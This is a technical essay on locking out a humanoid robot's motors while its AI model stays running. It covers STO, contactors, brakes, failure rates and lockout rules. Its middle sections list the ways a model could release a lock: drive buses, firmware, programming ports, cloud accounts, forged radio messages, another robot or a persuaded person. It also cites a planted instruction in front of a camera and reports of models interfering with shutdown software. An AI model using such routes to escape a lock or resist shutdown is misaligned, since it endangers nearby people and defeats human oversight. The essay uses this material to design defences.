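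A stopped axis can also restart sooner than people expect. By default, if STO stops a running axis on the Kollmorgen drive, someone has to disable the axis, restore the inputs, clear the fault and enable the axis again. Under a different setting, the axis restarts as soon as the inputs return to 24 V. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe Torque Off function* warns of the same behaviour in the company's drives and therefore rules out even brief cleaning under STO. An engineer should check this setting on all 30 drives. The default is better, but ordinary software can still send the commands it requires, so the model must not be able to control the two inputs.

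A rarer fault can turn a motor while STO is active. If two power transistors fail in the wrong combination, a steady current flows through the windings and creates a magnetic field that doesn't rotate. Yaskawa explains that this produces no torque in an induction motor. A permanent-magnet motor, the usual type in robot joints, turns until its magnets line up with the field and then stops. The rotor can move by up to 180° divided by the number of pole pairs. SEW-Eurodrive gives the same figure and calls the failure extremely rare.

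The gearbox determines how much of that movement reaches the limb. If a joint motor in the example robot has 10 pole pairs, the rotor can turn up to 18°. Behind a 100:1 gearbox, a hand 60 cm from the joint would move about 2 mm. Behind a 10:1 gearbox, which is closer to what some legged robots use, it would move about 19 mm, enough to trap a fingertip. STO can't prevent this movement because the damage is past the point where STO blocks the signals. A contactor or connector can prevent it once the capacitors have drained.

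### Braking before the cut and holding afterwards

IEC 61800-5-2, the international standard for safety functions in drives, defines safe torque off (STO) and several related functions. One of these, safe stop 1 (SS1), is the drive's version of a category 1 stop. Kollmorgen's *AKD2G Servo Drive* (2023) explains that the drive brings the motor to a standstill and cuts its power after a set time.

The time limit is there in case the braking fails. *Operational Safety*, a chapter in the manual for an Omron mobile robot, describes an emergency stop in which the motors first brake the robot and then lose power, even if the controlled stop has failed. The limit should be short because the motor stays powered until the limit expires. An arm moving at 1 m/s that slows at 4 m/s² stops in 0.25 s, so a limit of 0.4 s would leave a reasonable margin. If the braking failed and the arm kept moving at 1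 m/s, it would travel 40 cm before losing power.

Safe brake control (SBC) switches the current that holds a joint's brake open. Kollmorgen's *AKD2G-Sxx with Functional Safety Option 2* (2026) describes a drive that combines STO, SS1, SBC and a brake test, all at safety integrity level 3, which corresponds roughly to performance level e. This rating does not cover the brake attached to the drive. Kollmorgen's *MKD Product Safety Guide* requires the designer to calculate the rating of SBC across the whole drive system. A worn brake lining can let an arm slip even when the electronics have removed the current correctly.

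It is better to close the brake while the motor is still holding the load, and then remove the torque. STO removes torque almost at once, but a brake takes time to close, as Schneider Electric points out. If the gap is 100 ms, a freely falling load drops about 5 cm before the brake catches it, though friction in the gears would reduce this. The delay in SS1 gives the brake time to close before the torque is removed.

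Brakes controlled by ordinary firmware can undo much of the protection gained by removing power from the motors. Hyundai Robotics' *Movement without drive power* describes a menu on the handheld control panel that releases an arm's brakes while its motors are off, so that workers can free someone the arm has trapped. Hyundai warns that the arm may sag or drop, and recommends supporting it first, for instance with a crane. If a robot's model computer could send the same kind of command, the model could drop a limb without using a motor.

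The current that holds the brakes open should pass through the safety controller, either through safe brake control (SBC) or through the same contactors that feed the motors. A rescuer still needs a way to open a brake, and a hand lever or a separate battery-powered release kept in a locked box would provide one that software can't access.

Brakes aren't always desirable on a robot that moves around. Boston Dynamics leaves Spot Arm's joints unlocked after a safety stop because a stiff arm could flail, or the robot could fall onto it and fail to settle in a stable position. Frequent hard stops may also damage brakes. Miller, whose welding robot has a brake in each joint, tells users not to press the emergency stop or cycle the power often. For a planned lockout, it makes sense to bring the robot to rest before anyone presses the button.

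### A separate supply for the motors

A contactor is a heavy-duty switch that an electromagnet holds closed. When the electromagnet loses current, a spring opens the switch. Two contactors in series in the motor branch can cut the 54 V supply to all 30 drives, and the second can still cut power if the first one's contacts weld together. The model computer stays on because its branch splits off between the battery and the contactors. Many drives accept a separate low-voltage supply for their electronics, which lets them keep sending joint angles while the motors have no power.

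Contactors help only if the right device controls them. *Safety System*, a chapter in the manual for an older ABB robot, describes a monitored safety circuit that switches the motors through a relay. The robot's computer can break the circuit in two places, which is useful for stopping. But in manual mode, it also closes the relay once an operator presses the enabling switch and the circuit is intact. This is reasonable when the computer runs a conventional robot program, but when it runs a large AI model, only the safety controller should be able to energise the contactors' coils.

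The drives should stop producing torque before the contactors open. While a motor slows a limb, it acts as a generator and sends energy back to the supply. The battery normally absorbs this energy, but if the contactors open first, it can only go into the drives' capacitors. If the example robot's drives recovered all the energy of a falling arm after the contactors had opened, the voltage on their 5 mF of capacitors would rise from 54 V to about 87 V, which could destroy them. According to Boston Dynamics' *Electrical Interface*, Spot's battery reaches 58.8 V at full charge, and a clamp circuit keeps the supply from exceeding 72 V when the motors feed energy back. Triggering STO a few tens of milliseconds before the contactors open avoids most of the problem. It also reduces arcing, because the contacts open with almost no current flowing.

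Closing the contactors again can damage them too, because empty capacitors draw a large current for an instant. With 54 V and a wiring resistance of 0.05 Ω, the peak would be over 1,000 A, which could weld the contacts shut and prevent the next lockout from cutting power to the motors. Designers usually charge the capacitors through a resistor before closing the contactors. A 20 Ω resistor limits the current to 2.7 A and charges the capacitors in about half a second.

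The resistor needs its own switch. If an installer connects it permanently around the contactors, up to 36 W can still reach the drives while the contactors are open. In principle, that is enough to lift the 4 kg arm at almost 1 m/s. A charger socket on the drives' side of the contactors can also power the drives while the contactors are open, and it can supply far more power. An inspector should trace every wire that reaches the drives and measure the voltage there with the contactors open and the charger connected.

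Restoring power is also hazardous because the drive may start immediately, without a new start command, if both STO circuits are closed and a continuous start signal is present. ABB warns that a drive without power cannot detect or record a change in its STO circuit. The contactors should therefore close only while STO is active, and the release procedure has to include a separate start.

### Connectors, pins and removed limbs

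Unplugging the motor power connector leaves a visible gap in the circuit. A manual disconnect switch in the motor branch also cuts the power, with less wear. Neither has a coil that software could energise to restore power. Someone could still reconnect the power by hand, so a lock must cover the loose plug or a padlock must hold the switch open.

Many robots have no connector for the motor branch alone, so removing the battery also switches off the model unless the computer has another source of power. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide*, written in 2019 for an early version of the robot, describes how to change Spot's battery without restarting its computers. The operator first connects an external supply, which Boston Dynamics calls shore power, and the motors will not turn on while that cable is in place. Removing the battery without the cable shuts the computers down, and they may not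 save logs that an investigation would need. Before relying on a similar feature as a lock, an engineer should find out whether wiring or software keeps the motors off.

A steel pin through both sides of a joint stops it from turning whatever the electronics do, even if the motor has power, and it also holds the limb against gravity. The pin must be strong enough to withstand the motor's torque. If a hip motor can produce 100 N·m and the pin sits 4 cm from the joint's axis, the pin has to resist 2,500 N. A 6 mm pin of ordinary steel would easily hold, but a 3 mm pin would probably shear.

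Thirty pins would take a long time to fit and check, so it is usually better to pin the joints that carry weight and cut power to the rest. A clamp can hold a limb that slides. Hello Robot's Stretch is a wheeled research robot with an arm that slides on a vertical mast. The *Quick Start Guide* for an earlier version tells owners to clamp the mast below the shoulder before switching the robot off, so that the arm can't drop.

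Removing an arm or tool is the most certain method because the robot can no longer move it. The model can keep running, but it no longer receives readings from the missing joints, and the robot's software may not start without them. Removal also takes time and disturbs evidence if the fault was in the joint. It suits a blade or powered screwdriver, because these tools rarely affect the test, but is less suitable for an arm whose behaviour is under investigation.

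### When someone has to touch the robot

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to control hazardous energy while people service machines. OSHA (1989) expected the rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, to prevent about 122 deaths and 28,400 lost-workday injuries each year. The rule relies on the "energy isolating device", which eCFR's *29 CFR 1910.147* defines as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy. The definition includes manual circuit breakers, disconnect switches and blocks, but excludes push buttons, selector switches and "other control circuit type devices".

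A control circuit only sends a signal. When someone presses a stop button, full power is still present at another switch, and a short circuit, a stuck relay or a new command can let it through. J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices* concludes that turning a machine off at its power switch, or pressing its emergency stop, will not normally count as lockout. The training provider OSHAcademy also lists relays and programmable controllers among the devices that do not qualify as energy isolating devices.

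Most of the methods described so far do not meet this definition. Software commands and STO are control functions. Contactors break the supply, but they are electrically operated switches, and a fault in the controller could close them while someone's hand is in the mechanism. A padlocked disconnect switch in the motor branch meets the definition. OSHA's wording also requires that a manual switch open every ungrounded conductor and that no pole can be operated independently. So if neither battery terminal connects to the robot's frame, the switch should break both conductors together.

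Even then, the rule counts the robot as energised while it contains stored energy. With a 2 kΩ resistor to drain them, the example robot's capacitors would take about 24 seconds to fall from 54 V to 5 V. The person doing the work should measure the voltage, since a broken resistor would leave the capacitors charged.

The choice of lock for a test depends on whether a person will put any part of their body where the robot could hurt them. If everyone stays outside its reach, STO with contactors is a reasonable lock. If an engineer has to replace a cable inside the elbow, someone should open the disconnect, fit a padlock and keep the key, and support any limb that could fall. The model can stay on throughout because its power supply is separate. The same precautions apply to small tasks, such as moving the robot's fingers into position by hand, because a gripper can injure someone as easily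 during a ten-second job as during a long repair. OSHA's exception for minor servicing, which J. J. Keller mentions, covers routine work during production, so it is a poor fit for fault-finding on a robot that has just behaved unexpectedly.

Manufacturers divide the tasks in much the same way. *Safeguarding Tips*, from an industrial robot manual, requires the emergency stop whenever the equipment is idle and lockout during maintenance. SEW-Eurodrive prohibits using Safe Torque Off (STO) for maintenance and repair.

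### How often the lock might fail

Safety engineers estimate how often the parts of a stopping circuit will fail in a way that leaves the motors powered. They express this as dangerous failures per hour and add the figures for every part that has to work. Suppose the example robot has an emergency-stop button with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, a safety controller at 1 × 10⁻⁸ and an STO function at 5 × 10⁻⁹ in each drive. These figures are illustrative, but the one for STO is close to the 4.14 × 10⁻⁹ that *Safety data*, from the manual for an ABB drive, lists.

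| Part | STO in thirty drives | One contactor pair instead |
|---|---|---|
| Button | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Safety controller | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Removal of motor power | 30 × 5 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total per hour | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Average time between dangerous failures | 5.6 million hours | 20 million hours |
| Performance level band | d | e |

ISO 13849-1 sets level d at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and level e at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. With thirty drives, the robot's total failure rate is in the band for d, even though each drive alone is within the band for e. Using a single contactor pair brings the total into the band for e. A low total isn't enough to meet a level, because the standard also has requirements for how the circuit is built and how well it detects its own faults.

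The result depends heavily on the choice of drive. Kollmorgen's *AKD Safety* gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the STO input of an older drive family, which meets level d. Thirty of these would total about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is in the band for level b. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that all thirty drives meet level d, even though the robot's complete stopping function is two levels lower.

The sum also depends on what the safety function has to achieve. Counting all thirty drives assumes that one powered joint is enough to hurt someone, which is right for a lock meant to stop the whole robot. If people can reach only one arm with seven joints, the designer might justify counting seven drives, which lowers the total to 6.5 × 10⁻⁸. The rest of the robot then needs its own protection, and the designer can't ignore a hazard such as a falling leg to get a lower total.

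Adding the rates also assumes that the parts fail independently, which may not hold for the contactors. Suppose each contactor sticks closed once in a million hours and a daily test finds a stuck one. The chance of both sticking independently between tests adds only 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. But if 2% of failures affect both at once, for example because the same current surge welds both sets of contacts, these failures add 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is almost the entire rate for the pair. If the share were 10%, the total for the robot would rise to 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, back in band d.

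The drives can also fail together, since all thirty may come from the same faulty batch or overheat in the same enclosure. If they share one pair of STO wires, damage that connects both wires to 24 V will keep every motor live. Using contactors and STO together protects against most of these faults. The total then falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, nearly all of it from the button and the controller, which both methods share. Adding more protection at the motors would therefore achieve very little, and it would make more sense to buy a better button.

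These figures cover only random hardware failures. They exclude design errors, wiring mistakes, and the risk that a robot falls when it loses power. A robot in band e can still have a lock that its own software can open, because every component works as intended when the model sends a valid release command.

### How existing robots cut motor power

Spot comes closest to what this job requires. Its lockout button mechanically disconnects motor power, and software can't turn the motors on while the button is engaged. A blue light shows that the computers are running with the motors locked. In Boston Dynamics' *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023), switching on the computers, resetting the lockout and starting the motors are three separate steps. With its motors off, Spot runs for 180 minutes on a 564 Wh battery, an average draw of 188 W. At that draw, the example humanoid's battery would last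 a little over five hours, rather than the ten hours calculated from an assumed draw of 100 W.

Spot also has a connection for an external lock. Its motors have power only while pins 6 and 19 in each payload connector are joined. A different pair of pins controls power to attached equipment, so an engineer could put a key switch in the motor loop and leave a computer on the robot's back running the model. The loop is still a control circuit in OSHA's terms, and opening it makes a standing robot drop.

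Spot also has a weaker method that is easy to confuse with the lockout button. An authorised program can turn the motors on and off through a software service described in Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*. Any active emergency stop blocks the motors from starting, but some of those stops are also software. Even the lockout button may not be enough for lifting Spot. The 2019 guide allowed people to handle the robot once the lockout was engaged, but Boston Dynamics now tells them, in *Safe Handling for Spot*, to power it off first. An engineer who wants to keep a model running on board should therefore avoid jobs that involve lifting the robot.

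Other robots vary widely, including in what their red buttons do:

| Robot and control | What happens to the motors | Is the computer on? | What brings motion back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, lockout button | A mechanical break removes their power | Yes | A person resets the button, then a command starts the motors |
| Stretch 4, runstop button | Firmware blocks the main joints | Yes | Holding the button for more than two seconds, or restarting the robot |
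| Opentrons Flex, emergency stop | Movement stops and vertical brakes close, but the gripper's jaw motors stay on | Yes | Releasing the button, then confirming on the screen or in an app |
| Kinova MOVO, emergency stop | They lose power; wheels and arms have no brakes | No, the robot shuts down | Switching the robot on again |

The button on Stretch 4, Hello Robot's research robot, looks like an emergency stop, but the company's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* states that it is not one and carries no safety guarantee. Restarting the robot undoes the stop, because motion is enabled at startup. On an earlier model, the button stopped only the base, lift and arm, according to the company's *Robot Safety Guide*. The head, wrist and gripper use separate servos, and Hello Robot's *Safely backdriving the robot* warns that these may still be holding their position when someone tries to move them. To lock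 a Stretch properly, a team would have to add a disconnect to the motor supply, or remove the battery and power the computer separately.

The two designs that leave motors on do so for sensible reasons. Opentrons' *E-stop* says that the laboratory robot keeps its jaws powered so that it won't drop what it is carrying. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* (2026) describes a mobile robot that maintains motor torque after an emergency stop so that it won't slide down a slope. Both designs are useful for stopping a robot in the middle of a job, but neither locks it. Kinova's *E-Stop* says that pressing the button shuts the MOVO robot down. This would stop any model on its onboard computer along with the motors, so an engineer could not question the model. Kinova also warns that MOVO will tend to roll if it is on a slope.

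Universal Robots' arms cut motor power and brake every joint in a category 0 stop. That suits a lockout, as long as the owner also checks whether a program on the network can power the arm up again. The Unitree G1 is much harder to lock. The stop command in the Siemens test cell left it standing with its leg motors on. Until Unitree or an independent engineer can show that the G1 has a circuit that cuts motor power separately, a buyer should assume that stopping it depends on software. The buyer should also plan to seat the robot and disconnect its battery before anyone touches it.

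Some robots let the owner decide how much control software has. On Husarion's Panther, a wheeled robot, ordinary software can trigger the emergency stop. Husarion's *EMU Configuration* describes a small switch on the circuit board that sets whether software commands can change the robot's physical state. A switch like this costs very little. Its position should be on the inspection checklist, because the model might be able to undo the lock on one robot but not on an otherwise identical one.

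## Keeping the lock out of the model's reach

A contactor that cuts power to every motor doesn't work as a lock if the model can close it again. The lock must therefore hold even if every program on the model's computer is hostile, has every password stored there, and can send any signal over every wire and radio link it can reach. The computer still can't turn a key or plug in a cable. A design fails if it relies on the model not trying to release the lock.

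This test is useful even if the model isn't malicious. A bug can trigger an enable command, and an intruder who takes over the computer can send one. The model can also pick up bad instructions from its surroundings. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six current models on robot arms, and one task included a note in front of the camera with an instruction to put a power bank in water. Without added safeguards, the models caused harm or a clear risk of it in 9.06% to 76.92% of runs, although the team had built the tasks around hazards. The nonprofit Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models had also interfered with software meant to shut them down.

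The test is only about releasing the lock, because a model computer that can restore motor power could injure someone. Letting the computer stop the robot at any moment is a nuisance, but a fairly harmless one if the robot sits down before its motors turn off.

### Tracing every write path

A write path is any route by which the model computer can affect whether the motors have power. The most reliable way to find these routes is to work backwards from the motors, because working forwards from the model tends to reveal only the routes the designers intended. An engineer lists everything that can control the safe torque off (STO) inputs, the contactor coils and the brakes, then everything that can change those things, and continues until each branch ends at a person or the model computer.

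The survey by Feng and colleagues helps with the list because it names the interfaces between a robot's layers, from low-level buses near the motors to remote interfaces and software updates at the top. The trace might produce this list for the example humanoid.

| Write path | What the model computer could do | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Motion bus | Send an enable command to every drive | Put the STO inputs on separate wires from the safety controller |
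| Drive settings | Turn on automatic restart, or change what an input does | Protect the settings with a hardware switch, and compare them with a saved copy |
| Firmware updates | Replace the software in a drive, a brake circuit or the safety controller | Accept only signed updates, and none while the robot is locked |
| Safety controller's programming port | Load a program that ignores the lock | Leave the port unconnected, and require a key for programming |
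| Wireless remote | Imitate the remote, or change its messages on the way | Connect the receiver straight to the safety controller, and authenticate the messages |
| Remote driving | Open a session in which a distant operator, or a program posing as one, enables the motors | Give remote operators no way to release the lock |
| Cloud account | Log in as the owner and enable the motors from a web page | Make the safety controller ignore enable commands from the cloud |

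The motion bus, which carries movement commands to the drives, is the busiest path and usually the easiest to close. If the STO inputs have their own wires, enable commands from the model computer have no effect. Some drives instead receive STO as a message on the same bus, so the lock depends on how well that message is protected.

Settings and updates are harder to deal with because a change made before a lockout can still affect it. A program that turns on automatic restart on Monday can affect a lockout on Friday, and an update can be stored on a disk and take effect only at the next restart. Before a lockout, someone should compare the settings and software versions with a saved copy, using a computer that the model can't reach. While the robot is locked, the safety controller should block all updates so the software stays the same throughout the test.

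A digital signature proves who issued an update and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the update is free of faults. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the controller should block any rollback to it.

The cloud account is easy to miss because the robot's wiring diagram wouldn't show it as a connection between the model and the enable command. If the manufacturer lets owners enable the motors from a web page, a model with web access and the owner's saved password could send the command over Wi-Fi to the manufacturer's server, which would pass it back to the robot.

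If the model runs remotely, the trace has to start outside the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest movement model in November. The model runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. The model computer is therefore a machine in a data centre, and the trace has to include every device that accepts messages from that machine.

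Developers can also create a write path without noticing. Hansen and Xu show the reasoning model ER 2 running Boston Dynamics' Spot by calling the robot's navigation and arm functions as tools. Spot's software also has a function that turns on the motors. If a developer gives the model that function as a tool, the model gains a write path, although Spot's mechanical lockout button would still block it.

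The model could get the lock released without using any wires or software on the locked robot. Hansen and Xu describe several robots working together under ER 2, and a second robot could press the first one's reset button. A humanoid with locked legs and free arms might reach a button on its own chest. Controls that release the lock therefore need a removable key and should be out of reach of any limb that still has power. The model might also use its speech or internet links to persuade a person to release the lock.

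### A layout for the example robot

In a sound layout, the safety controller has its own box and voltage converter, which draws power from the battery ahead of the contactors. Two wires run from the controller to the STO inputs of the 30 drives, and two more feed the coils of the contactors. The current that holds the brakes open also passes through the controller. It reads the stop button, a tilt sensor, and small auxiliary contacts that show whether the contactors have opened.

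A key switch on the robot has LOCK, RUN and PROGRAM positions, and the key comes out only in LOCK. One of the switch's contacts signals the key's position to the safety controller. Other contacts, in the wires to the STO inputs and the contactor coils, close only in RUN. In LOCK, those inputs and coils have no voltage, so the controller can't power the motors even if its program is corrupted. After the robot has sat down and a lamp shows that the motors are off, the person in charge turns the key to LOCK and takes it away.

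The model computer has only two connections to the safety controller, and each carries information in one direction. One carries the robot's status, such as "locked" or "motors off", from the controller to the model computer, because the engineers will want it in their test records. This connection passes through an opto-isolator, a component in which a small light shines on a sensor. The sensor can't send anything back to the light, so the model computer can't send anything to the controller through this connection.

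The incoming connection is a single wire, normally at 24 V, that lets the model signal a stop. If the voltage drops because the model signals a stop, the computer crashes, or the wire breaks, the controller stops the robot and stores the stop in memory. The stop stays stored even if the voltage rises again, and only a person at the robot can clear it.

The rule for motor power is then short:

motor power allowed = key in RUN **and** no stored stop

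The model computer can create a stored stop, but it can't erase one or turn the key. Its signal can only switch the motors off or have no effect. There are only four combinations of key position (RUN or not) and stored stop (present or absent), so an engineer can set up each one, switch the model's wire off and on, and confirm that this never turns the motors on. A network connection that accepts thousands of messages would be far harder to check.

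A careless version of this robot could have nearly the same parts, but with the key wired only as an input to the safety controller's program, with no contacts in the power-control wires. The engineers want to see the controller's fault codes on their screens, so someone runs a USB cable to the model computer from the controller's programming port, which supplies the codes but also accepts new programs.

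That cable leaves one path open from the model computer through the USB port to the safety controller's program, and from there to the STO inputs and the contactor coils. STO and the contactors are supposed to back each other up, but the same program controls both, and the model computer can now replace that program.

An inspector can check in a few minutes whether the model computer can reach the safety controller. With the robot seated and its battery disconnected from the motors, the inspector runs the manufacturer's programming tool on the model computer. If the tool finds the safety controller, the cable between the two has to be removed. A one-way status line can supply the fault codes instead.

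### The Triton intrusion

A petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia had a similar weakness in 2017. Its Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were designed to shut down equipment if the process became dangerous. They were separate from the computers that ran the plant day to day. Each controller had a key switch that blocked changes to its program when turned to "run".

Staff had left the safety controllers' key in the programming position. Intruders moved through the plant's network to a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers, and loaded their own code from there. The security company FireEye, which investigated, named the malicious software Triton. The intruders could in principle have prevented the controllers from acting in an emergency.

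The plant escaped harm because of a mistake in the attack. Each controller had redundant processors that compared their results. When they found a mismatch in the code, the controllers shut down the process safely, which led the owner to investigate. A more careful intruder might have stayed hidden until the plant needed its safety system.

Later analyses found that once the code was in the controller's memory, the intruders could keep using it even if someone turned the key back to "run". After a suspected intrusion, the team therefore has to reload the safety controller's software from a trusted copy and check it before relying on the lock again.

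Triton also shows why the example robot has its key contacts in the power-control wires. The key left in PROGRAM at the Saudi plant didn't affect daily work, so nobody had a reason to notice it. The robot's motors have no power in PROGRAM, so anyone who leaves the key there will find that the robot doesn't move and will probably correct the mistake the same day.

The Triton intruders were skilled people with plenty of time, and no robot's model is known to have reprogrammed a safety controller. But the coding agents that now control some robot arms routinely write and run software, so if a model can reach a programming port, it would be unwise to rely on the port being hard to use.

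### Safety messages over an untrusted network

A wire from the stop button to the safety controller is the simplest connection, but a walking robot can't trail one behind it. Its stop signal may have to travel by radio, or through a network that also carries camera images and commands from the model. Safety engineers handle this with a method called the "black channel". They assume the network may damage, delay or lose any message, and they put all the protection in the devices at each end, so the network equipment needs no safety rating.

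The international standard IEC 61784-3 sets out the principles for sending safety messages over a network. The sender adds a counter, a connection identifier and a checksum, which is a number calculated from the rest of the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. A gap in the counter shows that a message was lost, and the identifier shows whether a message was meant for a different machine. If no valid message arrives within a set time, the receiver goes to its safe condition. Industrial protocols such as PROFIsafe, CIP Safety and Safety over EtherCAT (FSoE) work broadly this way.

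The method is very good at catching accidental damage to messages. Suppose a handheld stop device sends the example robot 100 messages a second, or 360,000 an hour. If noise damages one in 100,000, the robot receives 3.6 damaged messages an hour. A good 32-bit checksum misses about one in 4.3 billion of these, so about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors an hour go undetected. Designers commonly allot 1% of a safety function's failure limit to communication errors. At performance level e, that is 10⁻⁹ an hour, which the link just meets.

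The checksum does not protect against deliberate forgery. Its formula is public, so a hostile program can write a false message and calculate the correct checksum for it. The program can also get the identifier and the next counter value from the traffic it reads. A receiver that checks only for accidental errors will accept the forged message.

Even if the radio link is used only to stop the robot, a program that can forge its messages could keep the robot moving after a person has pressed stop. The robot stops when messages cease, so the handheld device has to keep sending the equivalent of "no stop requested". When someone presses the button, the device changes the message or goes silent, but the program could keep sending the normal message.

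The remedy is a message authentication code. The handheld device and the safety controller share a secret key, and the sender uses it to calculate a code for each message. A program without the key can only guess the code. With a fairly short 64-bit code and 1,000 guesses a second, its chance of success in a year would be about one in 600 million.

| Problem | Checksum, counter and time limit | With an authentication code as well |
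|---|---|---|
| Noise changes a message | Detected | Detected |
| A message goes missing or arrives late | Detected; the robot stops | Detected; the robot stops |
| A program forges a message | Not detected | Detected, if the program doesn't have the key |
| A program replays an old message | Detected only until the counter repeats | Detected, if the counter never repeats under the same key |
| A program blocks every message | The robot stops | The robot stops |

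Whether the counter prevents replay depends on its size. At 100 messages a second, a 16-bit counter starts again after about 11 minutes, and the receiver could then accept a recorded message as new. The counter has to be long enough never to repeat while the same key is in use, and the authentication code has to cover it.

A delayed release command is more dangerous than a replayed one. Suppose the model computer relays messages between a remote control and the safety controller. A technician sends a genuine release, but the computer holds it back. The technician assumes the radio has failed and reaches into the robot, and the computer then delivers the message. The safety controller accepts it because the code is correct and the counter is new. To prevent this, the safety controller can send a random number when someone asks for a release and accept only a reply that contains the number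 and arrives within a few seconds. A simpler option is to have no release command on the network and use the key on the robot instead.

The secret key also has to be kept off the model computer, which could otherwise produce valid codes for false messages. NVIDIA's Holoscan Sensor Bridge links sensors and motors to the company's robot computer over Ethernet. NVIDIA lists a safety protocol for the data separately from MACsec, which authenticates devices and encrypts traffic on a network link. MACsec can keep unauthorised devices off the link, but it can't stop false messages from a hostile program running on an authorised device, because those messages really do come from that device.

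Weak control links are common enough to plan for. In 2019, the security company Trend Micro reported that radio remotes from several makers, for cranes and other industrial machines, accepted forged or replayed commands. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1, that let someone within radio range take control of the robot's computer. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had fixed most of the problems. Such flaws will keep appearing, which is another reason to assume that an intruder could gain full control of the model computer. With the layout above, that intruder could read the camera and stop the robot but could not power the motors.

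### When the remote link fails

In August 2026, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell onto its back during a demonstration and thrashed its arms and legs. Its remote-control link had reportedly failed. NDTV (2026) reported that several engineers tried to hold the robot down and seemed unable to switch it off quickly. The report relies on a social media video and doesn't name the manufacturer or confirm the cause. The robot may have thrashed because software written to keep it upright kept trying to correct its balance after it fell.

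Whatever the cause, the video shows why a stop can't depend on the same link as the driving commands. If both use one radio channel, an operator who loses control of the robot also loses the ability to stop it. The example robot has a separate radio receiver for the handheld stop device, connected directly to the safety controller. Losing that link also triggers a stop. A button on the robot's body can stop it too, but nobody should have to reach between flailing limbs to press it.

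If the link fails while the example robot is upright, the safety controller should start the fixed sitting routine and cut motor power once the robot is down, or after a short time limit if the routine fails. If the tilt sensor shows that the robot is lying down, the controller should cut power immediately, because the robot can't fall any further and keeping the motors powered could hurt people trying to help. An engineer should test both cases, preferably with the robot on a mat and in a slack safety strap.

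A shorter time limit for declaring a link lost makes the robot stop sooner but makes false stops more likely. If the robot waits 200 ms, a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 20 cm before the stop begins. At 100 messages a second, 200 ms means 20 missing messages in a row. Losses come in bursts, for instance when someone stands between the antennas, so the team has to measure them in the building where the robot will work. If the radio instead lost 1% of messages at random, a gap that long would practically never happen.

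Once the robot is locked, the stored stop should remain in place even if the connection drops and returns. Some remote controls reconnect automatically and resume the last command, which is dangerous during a lockout. A good check is to switch the remote off and on several times while the robot is locked, then do the same with the Wi-Fi router, measuring the voltage at the drives throughout.

### Whether a safety function should consult AI

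Keeping the model away from the lock may seem to conflict with where the industry is heading. Amit Goel, who works on robotics at NVIDIA, told the Wall Street Journal in a story carried by Mint that the "safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". A robot that understands its surroundings can keep working in situations where a simple sensor would stop it. NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, a package of safety hardware and software launched in June 2026, applies this idea.

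One part of Halos uses cameras mounted around a worksite. An AI system tracks people and vehicles in the images, and another program combines the views and discards reports that arrive too late. A simple state machine, a program with a fixed list of conditions and responses, then determines what the robot may do. The state machine runs on a "safety island", a section of the chip isolated from the main processors. According to NVIDIA's product brief for the IGX platform, the island has its own power rail and clocks, and a separate safety microcontroller sits elsewhere on the circuit board.

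The state machine can order a stop, change the robot's speed or temporarily mute the robot's own safety functions. In NVIDIA's example, a driverless forklift loading a trailer can mistake the trailer walls for obstacles and slow to a crawl or stop. Halos mutes the forklift's onboard protection when the cameras show no workers in the loading area, and restores it when someone enters. Another monitor looks for blocked cameras, failed lights and other conditions unlike those in the AI's training data. If it finds any, the forklift's own safety functions come back on.

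These are sensible precautions, and no AI model makes the final decision directly. But even a state machine that works perfectly can act on a false report that the area is empty. Suppose people enter the loading area 20 times a day and the cameras miss one entry in 10,000. That produces about 8 × 10⁻⁵ misses an hour, some 80 times the upper limit for performance level d. To get below the limit, the system would have to miss fewer than about one entry in 830,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 2.5 million entries without a miss, or more than 300 years at one site. NVIDIA's tools can generate simulated camera footage to provide more test entries, though simulated people may be easier to detect than real ones.

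Outside approval is still partial. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the forklift example as a safety concept. In June 2026, it was still inspecting the IGX Thor computer and Halos OS for certification readiness, according to Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026). NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* page refers readers to current third-party documents for what each configuration covers. A team putting a lock on the safety island also needs to know whether software on the main processors can change the island's program. NVIDIA shares its application note on safety only under a non-disclosure agreement, so an inspector should ask for it early.

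In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) take the opposing view that fixed programs should enforce fixed rules. They argue that simple monitors can easily enforce a rule such as "stop when a person is within half a metre", and would use language models for judgements that are hard to write as a rule, such as not handing over a tool blade-first. The team at Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, gave four models five numerical safety rules and ran 40 sessions of 100 commands each. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had few or no violations, while GPT-4o-mini had up to 13 in a session.

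A change meant to save memory produced the most worrying result. The team replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary, which cut most kinds of mistake by about half. But GPT-4o-mini's average number of violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session, even though the safety rules remained in its instructions. These were text-only tests of small, older models, so the counts are weak evidence about today's best models. But an update that improves a model's general behaviour can probably still make it worse at following one safety rule.

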